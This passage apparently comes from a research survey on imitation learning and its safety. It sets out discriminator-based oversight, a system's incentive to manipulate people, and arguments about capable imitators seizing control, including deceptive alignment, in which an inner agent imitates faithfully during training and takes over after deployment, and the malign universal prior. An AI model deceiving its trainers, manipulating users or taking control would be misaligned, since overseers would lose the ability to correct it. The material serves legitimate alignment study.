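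Nobody has to write a formal test of success, but Eva must be able to learn to tell success from failure. In the blocks example, Hugh now never lets the pile collapse, so a collapse always shows Eva that Arthur was stacking. If Arthur's training then produces some slow stacks, Eva learns to attribute slow stacks to Arthur, and Hugh has a reason to slow down. Once both take 10 seconds, Eva can only guess who is stacking, and Arthur has learned to stack slowly, which the original demonstrations didn't show.

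Christiano says that Arthur can learn to do whatever the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do. Suppose training fails, so that Arthur sometimes fails at a task where Hugh always succeeds. Eva can recognise success, so Eva can distinguish them. Eva's classifier divides the successful methods into a set $H$, attributed to Hugh, and a set $A$, attributed to Arthur. Arthur can't learn any method in $H$, and Hugh can't learn any method in $A$. The intersection can do the task if Eva can't learn such a division.

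The intersection of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities may be much weaker than either player. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but they share no way of moving. The intersection also depends on what Eva can detect. If she can notice a slight tremor in Arthur's movements, Hugh has to reproduce it. He therefore needs to understand Eva's judgments, through detailed feedback, a transparent model or her explanations. Christiano adds that Eva and Arthur need roughly equal ability, as experiments with generative adversarial models had found.

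He expects the result to be safe for two reasons. Arthur and Eva are trained only on the guessing game, so all the optimisation for real-world results happens in Hugh's decisions. Hugh is also very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so an Eva that can recognise catastrophic actions will attribute them to Arthur, and the designers can block any action that Eva rates as probably Arthur's. This second protection fails if Eva can't predict an action's consequences.

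After training, Arthur can usually act without involving Hugh. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspects a mistake, the process pauses before Arthur's chosen action takes effect. Hugh then studies the situation and chooses his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva guesses which action is whose. Arthur chooses every action as though this check will happen.

The meeting-halfway game resembles apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel and Ng introduced in 2004. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* explains that their algorithm repeatedly trains a classifier to distinguish the expert from every strategy found so far, then searches for a new strategy that the classifier labels as the expert's. In the meeting-halfway game, the expert changes his behaviour too. Standard adversarial training leaves out that step, so experiments with such training don't show how well the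 full procedure would work.

Cohen thought the game might combine the worst features of imitation and its alternatives, or at least do no better than imitation. The blocks example suggests otherwise, since the game can produce slow stacks and ordinary imitation can't. But Arthur gains no ability that Hugh lacks, and Hugh has to work hard to find a method they share.

Cohen also worried that Arthur would have an incentive to take over the world and switch Eva off. He later withdrew this concern for current adversarial systems, because in them Eva influences Arthur only through updates to Arthur's parameters, and Arthur does not model Eva's output as depending on the state of the world. He wasn't sure that the same would be true of every future design.

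### Matching people by changing them

A system scored on how well it matches people over time can improve its score by predicting them better or by making them easier to predict. Taylor and colleagues mention the related danger that a system told to do what a trusted human would have done might perform brain surgery on her to find out what that was.

The operator at the road crossing shows how much a system could gain by making a person more predictable. Her driving varies, so even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.331 as long as her behaviour stays the same. If something the robot did led her to drive normally 99% of the time instead of 90%, and slowly only 0.9% of the time, a perfect predictor's loss would fall to 0.059.

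Behavioural cloning on a fixed record gives the robot no incentive to manipulate the operator. The loss depends only on the probabilities that the policy gives to actions recorded before training, and the robot cannot change those actions. Manipulating her would raise the loss if it required the robot to give more probability to actions that don't appear in the record. The incentive appears when the robot is instead scored against what she does now, after working with it.

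In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied whether learning programs act on such an incentive. In one test, a program predicts two random numbers at each step. Its best immediate guess is zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other zero at the next step, so a bad guess now makes the next step easier to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never learned to do this.

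The result changed with the addition of an outer loop that trained many programs in parallel and periodically replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to give up accuracy now to make later predictions easier. The measure of performance was the same as before, but the outer loop selected programs that had already benefited from their earlier bad guesses.

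An outer loop isn't always necessary for this failure. In a second test, Q-learning, a standard method, failed in three of five runs even though it was set to maximize only immediate reward.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender that tries to predict which articles users will click. Adding the outer loop made its predictions more accurate and made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it can't show how large the effect is in reality. Moving the programs between separate copies of the environment largely prevented the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well for the recommender.

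Training on fixed recordings can create a similar loop if a company keeps making new ones. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which engineers optimise a model, its deployment changes the data, and they optimise again. People may become more alike even if nobody intends it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt that training on data from users who have already seen recommendations makes behaviour more uniform without making the users better off. A company may also have reasons to encourage such changes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms whose predictions strongly influence people can steer them towards more profitable behaviour. If the company also keeps whichever version best predicts its current users, it is running an outer loop much like Krueger's, even though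 each version learned from a fixed record.

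## Whether a highly capable imitator could become dangerous

The case for copying people depends on an imitator becoming safer as its predictions improve, but some critics think the opposite could happen at high levels of ability. They argue that a model may have to contain a planner to predict everything a person does, and that this planner may pursue aims the person never had. In a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments, most of them of this kind. Both the arguments and the replies are informal and concern systems that nobody has built yet.

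### The basic argument

Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell from a person, which would make it an extremely poor imitation. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so anyone who expects one to cause extinction has to explain how such strong training to resemble people could produce behaviour so unlike theirs.

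Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is only about extinction. An imitator could do a lot of harm short of that by copying harmful people. The conclusion also applies only to systems trained purely to imitate, which excludes chatbots trained with rewards. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term a serious danger, and they want regulators to restrict those agents without placing the same burdens on imitators.

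The informal argument that an advanced imitator would be safe depends heavily on the claim that it will imitate well. Behavioural cloning lowers the imitator's average loss on recorded actions, which doesn't directly test whether anyone can tell it from a person. Giving a one-in-a-million probability to some catastrophic action at every decision would raise its average loss by only about a millionth of a nat. Over a million decisions, it would have a 63% chance of taking that action at least once. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on the probability of such events for an imitator that can ask the demonstrator for help, but the informal argument covers imitators that can't.

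Even so, isolated errors are unlikely to add up to a takeover, which would require many actions serving one plan. The critics need to explain where such a plan would come from, and in most of the six arguments it comes from a subroutine inside the imitator. Cohen and Hutter rewrote all six as numbered premises. This matters because two of the originals are about other kinds of AI system, and the claim in a third is weaker than the one Cohen and Hutter rebut.

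### The attention director

The earliest argument that a highly capable imitator could become dangerous comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). In Cohen and Hutter's version, very good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to pay attention to and which thoughts to think, and those decisions serve the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and all its resources, so the part of the imitator that directs attention will try to get that control.

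Yudkowsky's post is about a question-answering system, which he calls an Oracle. He was replying to people who thought that such a system would need no goals, and he argued that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". He imagined an Oracle that fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions that take few resources to answer. He did not extend the argument to imitators of people in the post.

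Cohen and Hutter call the part of an imitator that directs attention a subagent. To choose between actions, the subagent needs a model of what each action leads to, and Cohen and Hutter compare two such models. The small model covers only the computation that produces the next prediction. The large model also covers how the subagent's choices affect the computer it runs on and, through the computer, the rest of the Earth. Both fit everything the subagent has observed, because engineers build computers so that a computation affects the outside world only through its output. The subagent should therefore prefer the small model, which is simpler and contains nothing outside the computation to take control of.

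A critic could answer that the imitator already needs a detailed model of the Earth to predict people, and that the Earth includes the computer. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner must be able to predict what would happen if it took actions it is not going to take. A description of the Earth, however good, includes only the actions the subagent really takes. The large model therefore needs an extra rule for inserting other possible actions into the computer's memory, which makes it more complex.

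A computation could also leak out of its hardware. Yudkowsky mentions in his post that a spinning hard drive moves nearby objects very slightly. Cohen and Hutter accept that leaks may be possible, but the subagent would have to exploit one for the first time without having seen it work, and they think useful leaks are very unlikely to happen by accident.

This reply is strongest for behavioural cloning on a fixed record, where no prediction affects the next. It is weaker if developers select systems by how well they predict over a longer period, as the outer loop did in Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's experiments. A subagent that emerged from such a process could have produced outputs that changed what it later had to predict. In that case, the small model would no longer fit everything the subagent had observed.

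### The Cartesian demon

Christiano's argument, from a 2016 blog post, is about an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Researchers call this weighting the universal prior, or the Solomonoff prior.

Some short programs simulate whole universes. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which restates the argument, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that produces very rich patterns from a few simple rules. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes and work out that a predictor elsewhere could be running their universe as a hypothesis about its data. They could then make their universe output a sequence that matches a record of human behaviour. The predictor would come to give the program more weight,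 and at an important moment the beings would change the output. An AI acting on the prediction might then build another AI that serves the beings. Cohen and Hutter named the argument after Descartes' worry that a demon was feeding him all his experiences.

Cohen and Hutter object that the beings can't see our data. They would have to pick a world at random from those that are important and easy to exploit, then pick the right place within it, such as the keyboard whose keystrokes the predictor is trying to predict. A simpler program would leave out the beings and make the same random choice directly. Both programs fit the record equally well, so more data doesn't change their relative weights. If describing the beings and their project takes 20 extra bits, the program without them has about a million times as much weight. Cohen and Hutter add that if the program with the beings really were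 simpler, we should also believe that a demon is behind our own experiences.

Christiano replied to Cohen that random choice is only one strategy open to the beings, and that they would use the best one they could find. He expects that one to do many orders of magnitude better. Their disagreement depends on the lengths of programs that nobody can write out. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* makes a separate objection, that it isn't clear how the beings could work out what to do to influence the universal prior, because they live inside a program and no program can compute the prior exactly.

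According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the advanced AI systems people will actually build. A neural network that has to choose its next action in a fraction of a second can't simulate a universe first, so a real imitator could fail in the same way only through a process that uses much less computation.

### Planning without human limits

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should learn a good approximation of the process that produces them, which includes planning. The approximation won't be exact. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or gains nothing from results beyond a certain level, and the imitator might learn the same kind of planning without the limit. Such a planner would probably have instrumental goals,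 such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any other aim.

Cohen and Hutter's version is more extreme. They claim that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would". In their scenario, the imitator's simplest description of some recorded actions is that they are optimal, so it acts optimally in similar situations, which typically means taking control of humanity to ensure X.

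Cohen and Hutter object that a predictor has to explain all of its data, and that a model in which people behave like people in most situations and like perfect optimisers in a few would be needlessly complicated. They add that developers couldn't create a dangerous imitator by collecting only optimal actions, because people can't recognise which actions are optimal. They also deny that any human action looks like optimal planning. Someone may agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, but this is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to guarantee the result.

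In a discussion with Cohen, Krueger came closer to claiming that the imitator would act optimally, which his post doesn't claim. He said his concern was superhuman planning, which he expects to be simpler than human planning by most reasonable standards. Cohen answered that a Bayesian predictor would immediately eliminate the hypothesis that the recordings show a superhuman planner, because for most goals such a planner would take over the world or do something similarly drastic, and the person in the recordings never does.

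An invented example shows when Cohen's answer works. Suppose the superhuman planner takes 50 fewer bits to describe than the human one, so the predictor starts with odds of about $10^{15}$ to 1 in its favour. At each recorded decision, the human planner gives a probability of 0.9 to what the person did, and the superhuman planner gives 0.5. After $n$ decisions the odds are

$$2^{50} \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^{n}$$

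The odds are even after 59 decisions, and after another 59 they favour the human planner by about $10^{15}$ to 1. Real datasets contain millions of decisions, so an advantage in simplicity disappears quickly if the two planners' predictions differ.

But if both planners give probability 0.9 to every recorded decision, the odds between them never change. This is a real possibility in Krueger's original example, where the imitator's planner differs from the person's only in how far ahead it looks. Suppose an operator steering a delivery robot with a joystick plans ten seconds ahead. A planner with all of her habits but no limit on how far ahead it looks might steer around a parked scooter exactly as she does. The two would act differently only when a longer plan achieved more, and her job offers few chances to take over anything. Cohen's elimination argument therefore works only if the recordings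 include situations in which the planners would act differently. A very broad dataset, such as most of what people have written, probably contains many more of these situations than a record of deliveries does.

Cohen and Hutter also consider a messy system that settles on an explanation close to the right one. They think training would correct it, because training scores each explanation by its own fit to the data, and an advanced learner would make a small change that improved the fit. This reply has the same limit, since the correction happens only if the two explanations fit the data differently.

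Krueger thought Cohen's argument was very good but hadn't decided whether it settled the matter. He pictured the learner as a neural network rather than a Bayesian predictor. Such a network may learn in jumps, learning to plan in general before it learns the limits and shortcuts of human planning. In between, there might be a dangerous period in which the network plans without them. During training on fixed recordings, however, the network's outputs have no effect on the world. The danger is greatest if developers deploy the system during this period, or if the system returns to planning this way in situations where they had too little data to teach the limits.

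In the post, Krueger gives several reasons for doubt. Mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless, and developers could choose a type of model that can't easily represent planning. He also mentions that the person may have information the imitator lacks, which could make the learned solution very different from the person's. A commenter suggested that a discriminator as capable as the imitator, with access to the imitator's internal states, could notice a plan that no person would make. Krueger replied that he was thinking of systems people might build in the coming decades, and he didn't expect imitators that good to arrive in time.

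### The superintelligent character

Cohen and Hutter drew an argument from Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story about an AI takeover. In this argument, an imitator trained on human text comes to treat its own recent output as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI. The expected continuation is that the AI takes control and humanity dies out, so the imitator acts it out. Branwen considers this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

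Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has no reason to treat its text as part of a takeover story unless someone gives it the opening of one. People can do that deliberately, and Cohen and Hutter cite ChaosGPT as an example. Even then, the imitator would predict what a human author would write next. That author can say that the character seized the world's computers, but she can't supply a plan that would really work. If someone connected her document to the internet while she was writing, the character still wouldn't take over.

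The reply assumes that the imitator is no better at planning than the authors it copies. This seems a fairly safe assumption about a pure imitator when the risk is extinction, but it offers less protection against smaller crimes. Many authors could write a convincing threatening e-mail for a character, and an imitator with access to an e-mail account could actually send one.

### The rational subroutine

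In a short post in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that anything able to simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning (working out which actions will achieve a goal) must contain the ability to do those things. The passage that Cohen and Hutter quote in their references contains only this claim. Their version of the argument adds that the subroutine for means-end reasoning would discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and would therefore take control.

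Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator may need to reproduce human reasoning, which they describe as good but a bit lazy. They see no reason why predicting people would require reasoning that uses every available resource for one goal.

They also think the argument skips a step between computing a plan and carrying it out. A planning subroutine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of what those actions do. If the imitator is predicting someone who wants to manufacture computers, the subroutine might work out a series of keystrokes that would send e-mails and move money. It stores the result in the computer's memory without sending any e-mails, and the rest of the imitator uses that result to predict what the person will type. The subroutine's own computation would carry out a dangerous plan only if its possible actions were writing values to memory and its goal depended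 on how those values affected the world. Predicting a person doesn't require solving that kind of planning problem.

Deploying the imitator closes some of the gap between predicting and acting, because its predicted keystrokes become real ones. They are still predictions of what the person would type, so harmful keystrokes would have to come from imitating a harmful person or from a bad prediction. The reply does not refute Yudkowsky's original claim, because an imitator of skilled people contains some ability to plan, which other software or later training could direct at a different goal.

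### An inner agent that waits for deployment

The last argument is adapted from a 2019 paper on learned optimisation by Hubinger and colleagues. They use the term deceptive alignment for a system that behaves as its trainers want during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. They write about reinforcement learning and claim only that this might happen. Hubinger has said he thinks the reasoning applies to all machine-learning training, including imitation.

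For an imitator, the argument concerns two neural networks that predict the recordings equally well. One works out what a person would do and outputs the result. The other contains a subagent with its own goal. The subagent believes that it is part of a program running on a machine on Earth, that its outputs during training determine how its parameters change, and that its outputs after deployment will affect the world. It therefore has the network imitate people faithfully throughout training, so that training doesn't remove its goal, and takes control after deployment. The two networks can't be told apart using the recordings, because both give the same probabilities during training.

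Cohen and Hutter doubt that the subagent would have these beliefs. Training keeps a subagent only to the extent that it helps with the current prediction. It can do that while treating the world as ending when the computation ends, and it need not identify itself with a particular program or machine. Existing planning algorithms work without any such concept of themselves. Like their similar reply about the attention director, this argument is less convincing if developers score the system over a long series of interactions, or let what it does now affect what it has to predict later.

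Their other objection is that training adjusts all of the network's parameters, including the subagent's. A network that imitates people well during training must contain some part that predicts what a person would do, which Cohen and Hutter call the subimitator. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to run the subimitator and approve its output. Something much simpler could do that equally well, so they expect training to replace the subagent with something that always approves, or to reuse its parameters for predicting people.

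Even a clever subagent that tried to protect itself could only approve the output or interfere with it. Interfering makes the predictions worse, which leads to changes in the subagent's parameters. If it always approves, it has no control over how training adjusts it, because changing thousands of parameters in a chosen direction would require many more options than these two.

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the same parameters might serve both the subagent and the subimitator, which complicates their case. They still expect the subagent to fade, and give the example of a network trained to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists behind audio recordings. If training stops using audio, the network gradually gets worse at recognising artists as its parameters adapt to pictures. They say the objection is not conclusive because it depends on the network's architecture, and nobody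 knows what architectures future AI will have.

The comparison with a rock assumes that the subagent adds nothing to the predictions, but an inner agent might survive because it improves them. Human brains are very complicated, but evolution and upbringing shaped them in ways that a good general reasoner could partly work out. Such a reasoner might be simpler to encode than a full model of a brain, and it could fill gaps in the recordings that a plain copy of past behaviour would leave. Training would then favour it for its accuracy. That wouldn't give it a long-term goal of its own, and none of the arguments gives a strong reason why predicting people should produce one.

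### What people would do with total power

Matthew Barnett, commenting in 2024 on a forum post of Cohen and Hutter's preprint, agreed with their conclusion but rejected their basic argument. He argued that no human has taken total control over humanity because no human has been able to. There is therefore no data on what people would do if they were able to, and an imitator that had the ability would have no human behaviour to copy. Barnett finds it easy to imagine that some people would subjugate everyone else if they could.

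Vasco Grilo, who had posted the preprint, replied that very few people would pursue that much power. Someone who received 10 million dollars, he said, would more likely invest it safely than risk it for a chance at 10 trillion. He also argued that people usually gain power gradually, and a good imitator would do the same. Barnett answered that gradual gains again reflect what people can do. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted 10 trillion dollars without the broad consent of others, if they could get and spend it.

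If Barnett is right, an imitator that accurately samples human behaviour could still seize power. Suppose an imitator of the general population faces a real opportunity to do so, and 1% of people would take it. A perfect imitator would take it 1% of the time. Given 300 independent opportunities, it would have about a 95% chance of taking at least one. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing the demonstrators carefully, but they would have to judge how someone would act in a situation that no one has ever been in.

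Extinction requires more than a takeover, and both men think the vast majority of people would not want it to happen. Barnett considers this weak grounds for confidence in an unprecedented situation. Still, his objection may be weaker against Cohen and Hutter's claim about extinction than against their claim about control. Barnett expects imitators to be safe because they won't be extremely powerful, but he warns that relying on a system's weakness is a poor long-term strategy.

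In the same discussion, Geoffrey Miller objected that some extremists do want human extinction or the deaths of billions of people, and that they could train an imitator on people like themselves. Grilo replied that such groups can't afford the most powerful models and that the leading models imitate a much broader population. His reply depends on the leading developers staying well ahead and on defence remaining easier than attack, neither of which is guaranteed by training a model to imitate people.

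Wei Dai worried in the *Just Imitate Humans?* discussion that people may be unsafe in extreme situations, which aren't limited to the temptation of power. Even an accurate imitator could easily end up in such a situation. If Cohen ran his many sped-up imitations, for example, they would be in conditions no demonstrator has ever experienced. The recordings show how a demonstrator behaves during a normal working day, and the imitator would have to extrapolate from that.

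### Whether an imitator can keep learning

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes grants that a pure imitator is probably safe, but he doubts that the most capable AI systems will be pure imitators. People can work on an unfamiliar problem for months or years and come to understand something nobody understood before. Byrnes thinks that a model trained to imitate people can reproduce things that take people a few seconds to figure out, but not this longer process.

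Byrnes explains this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by self-play. Suppose AlphaZero trains until it has a chess rating of 2500, grandmaster level, and another neural network then learns from a complete record of its progress from beginner to grandmaster. Byrnes is confident that this second network, with its parameters now fixed, can't continue the trend and reach 3500, far above any human. It can easily copy AlphaZero's current play, but to copy how AlphaZero improves, it would have to reproduce a long series of games, searches and parameter updates.

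Cole Wyeth, his opponent in this exchange, argues in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* that a faithful simulation of a human could run faster as computers improve and then work as a superhuman AI safety researcher. Wyeth thinks that future imitators could pass the chess test if they could use a chess simulator and play about as many games as AlphaZero. A good enough imitation of a person would learn, because people learn. He accepts that current methods don't imitate people faithfully enough for his plan.

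Byrnes replies that if developers instead add a separate learning method to an imitator, it is no longer a pure imitator, and the argument for its safety no longer applies. His example is a Pac-Man program trained to imitate people who were always kind to the ghosts. If the program then continues to learn by maximising its score, it will soon stop being kind to them. Wyeth wants to avoid this by making imitation the only objective, even for learning that continues over long periods. Both agree that this would require methods that don't exist yet, but Byrnes thinks the obstacle can't be overcome, while Wyeth expects researchers to overcome it at about the same time as similar obstacles for other AI systems.

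Cohen and Hutter's earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), proposes a cautious goal-seeking agent that asks a human mentor for help less and less often. An imitator should mostly act as the mentor would, and the main attraction of the cautious agent is that it might do significantly better than some mentors. Cohen and Hutter had only informal arguments that it would. If they and Byrnes are right about where higher performance comes from, pure imitators may well be safe, but developers will still have a strong incentive to build something else.

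## Theorems about copying alone: how small errors grow

A pure imitator with no hidden aim can predict its demonstrator almost perfectly on the recordings and still fail when it acts, because its own mistakes lead it into situations that no demonstrator faced. Researchers call this compounding error. It is the best understood weakness of imitation, and there are theorems about how much it can worsen performance.

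### The quadratic bound

Suppose the delivery robot makes $T$ decisions on a trip, and each decision receives a penalty from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible). On the operator's recorded trips, the imitator chooses a different action from hers in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of decisions. Assume for simplicity that she always does the same thing in the same situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the imitator's expected total penalty exceeds hers by at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

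Until its first mistake, the robot takes exactly the operator's actions, so it is still on one of her ordinary trips. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the error rate at step $t$ of her trips, the first mistake happens at step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that the recordings may be no guide at all, and in the worst case the robot pays 1 for that step and every later one:

$$\text{extra cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon$$

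If a mistake affected only the step where it happened, the extra cost would be at most $T\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is 0.1 out of a possible 100, while the quadratic bound is 10.

The higher figure is attainable. Suppose a robot errs only at the first step, on one trip in ten, by rolling down a ramp it can't climb. Its error rate averaged over 100 steps is 0.001, but each failed trip has a cost of 100, so the expected cost per trip is 10. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over the trip and the robot never recovered from one, the expected cost would be about 4.9.

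### Asking the demonstrator about the imitator's mistakes

An obvious remedy is to collect examples of what the operator would do after the robot's mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The operator drives, and behavioural cloning fits a first imitator to the recordings.
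2. The imitator drives. For each situation it gets into, the operator supplies the action she would have taken there.
3. The training program adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new imitator to the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the engineers keep the imitator that performs best in validation.

In early rounds the operator can also control the robot part of the time, so that a poor imitator doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

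After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about $uT\varepsilon$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations the imitators visited, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the operator takes over immediately afterwards. If she can always get the robot off the grass within five steps, $u$ is about 5, and $uT\varepsilon$ is 0.5 in the example above. But if a wrong action gets the robot hit by a bus, $u$ can be close to $T$, and the bound is quadratic in $T$ again. DAgger's advantage is therefore largest when someone can undo the mistake, which isn't possible for most of the disasters that worry safety researchers.

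The human's task is also difficult, because she has to judge situations she would never have got into, often without feeling the effect of her answers. The robot, meanwhile, has to make mistakes during training. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, where crashes do no damage. A person supplied the answers for a racing game, and a planning program supplied them for Super Mario Bros. Some later imitation methods request an answer only when their uncertainty is high, which reduces the number of questions.

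### Practising until the occupancies match

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) needs no further help from the demonstrator, but the robot has to practise. A common earlier approach was to infer a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour and then run reinforcement learning on that reward. Ho and Ermon (2016) considered this indirect and often slow, so they designed GAIL to learn the policy directly.

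Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, as in the discriminator training that Santana describes. *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a version in which an algorithm called TRPO updates the policy.

The earlier kerb example shows why training against a discriminator helps with compounding error. The operator spent about 1% of her time at the kerb, and the robot about 17%. An optimal discriminator given only the situation therefore assigns a 6% probability that a kerb position came from the operator, and 54% for any other position. With the reward $-\ln(1-D)$, where $D$ is that probability, the robot gets 0.06 per step at the kerb and 0.78 per step away from it. Behavioural cloning gives almost no weight to steering back from the kerb, but under this reward the robot gets more at every later step if it steers back.

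Zhou and colleagues worked out in September 2026 how much data and practice a method of this type needs. Their version penalises large adversarial rewards and adds a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy, which can be a behavioural clone. With $N$ recorded trips and $K$ practice trips, the gap between the agent and its target shrinks in proportion to $1/K + 1/N$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the gap takes about twice as much of both. The earlier methods of comparable generality in their survey need about four times as much to do the same.

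The proof assumes that the penalty weights stay fixed and that the families of functions used for rewards and values aren't too complex. It also assumes Bellman completeness, which means that the model estimating future reward can exactly represent the result of looking one step ahead, for every reward the method might learn. The gap is measured on the penalised objective, and the penalties can move the best policy away from the human's, so Zhou and colleagues warn that the fast rate doesn't carry over directly to the ordinary difference in performance. The main term in their bound on practice trips grows with the fifth power of the trip's length, so doubling the length multiplies that term by 32.

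### When longer tasks do no extra damage

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that ordinary behavioural cloning with the $-\ln p$ loss can do much better than the quadratic bound, which for many years had seemed to show that cloning was unsuited to long tasks. Their analysis compares whole trips instead of single steps.

Take a candidate policy that disagrees with the operator somewhere on a tenth of her trips. The chance that it agrees with her throughout 100 recorded trips is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000, however long the trips are. Recordings therefore eliminate policies that go wrong on many trips, and a trip without a disagreement costs exactly what hers would. For a demonstrator who never varies, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

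$$\text{lost reward} \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward for a trip, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ is the number of recorded trips. The horizon, which is the researchers' word for $T$, doesn't appear. With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded trips and 99% confidence, the imitator loses at most 1.5% of $R$, whether a trip has 100 steps or 10,000.

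This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who assumed only a low error rate per step. It does depend on several conditions:

- The demonstrator's exact policy is among the candidates. If the best candidate still disagrees with her at a small fraction of steps, a term proportional to $RT$ times that fraction returns, and more data won't remove it.
- $R$ doesn't grow with the horizon. This is true if the robot earns one payment per delivery. If it earns something at every step, the loss grows in proportion to $T$.
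- The set of candidates doesn't become more complex as the task gets longer, which usually means that one network with the same parameters chooses at every step.

People's behaviour also varies, as the operator's does at the road crossing. The loss then generally falls with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. If rewards arrive at every step, the number needed can grow with $T^2$ again. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case, even one that can question the demonstrator.

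They tested the theory by cloning neural networks with networks of the same design, so the first condition held. The loss didn't grow with the horizon for a simulated walker or an Atari game, but it did on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex policy. The experiments used no human demonstrator, so they don't show how closely a real person meets the conditions.

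The theorem also gives a safety guarantee if a trip earns a reward of 1 when it ends without a disaster and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 recordings, the added probability of disaster is at most 1.5% per trip. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 153 million recordings. Real imitators may be far safer than this worst-case bound, but the theorem can't show that with a realistic amount of data.

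### Steering angles and other continuous actions

Counting disagreements works for key presses and words but not for steering angles, because an imitator that outputs 12.001 degrees when the operator chose 12 counts as disagreeing with her. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that an imitator can have an arbitrarily small average error and still almost never match the operator exactly. The bounds above are then useless, and the outcome depends on whether small differences shrink or grow.

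Small copying errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the machine settles down by itself after a disturbance and the demonstrator's actions are smooth and predictable. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks of this kind on which every method fails if it learns only from recordings and produces a smooth policy that reacts only to the current situation. Over $T$ steps, the policy's error when acting is at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the recordings, up to a ceiling. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

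The proof uses a pair of machines that look identical in the recordings. In one instance, each step multiplies a small sideways offset by $1.5 + a$ on the first machine and by $-0.875 + a$ on the second, where $a$ is how strongly the controller reacts to the offset. The operator knows which machine she has, so she can cancel an offset in one step by using $a = -1.5$ on the first or $a = 0.875$ on the second. Her recordings contain no offsets, so an imitator that copies the recorded actions can't learn from them which reaction is right. The best compromise is $a = -0.3125$, with which the offset grows by 19% per step on both machines, from one millimetre to about a metre in 40 steps.

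Either machine would have settled if the robot had done nothing. In simulations on a task built this way, random actions beat all the learned policies over time. The cloned policy performed worse as training went on, even though its error on held-out recordings fell.

On unstable machines the error can grow by a factor of $2^T$, and no choice of policy avoids this if the learner has only recordings. On stable machines there are two ways to avoid it. In action chunking, the robot commits to several actions at a time and carries them out without taking new observations, which gives the machine's own stability time to damp the error. Engineers can also collect recordings that spread out around the usual path, so that the imitator sees how the operator corrects deviations from it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies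 both remedies and argues that a better learning procedure alone can't solve the problem.

These theorems describe worst cases. Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated walker that also has continuous actions, and its losses didn't grow with the horizon. The exponential result doesn't apply to language models, because they choose among discrete tokens.

### Copying the brake light

An imitator can also learn a wrong rule that gives a low error on the recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, whereas one that can't see it has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

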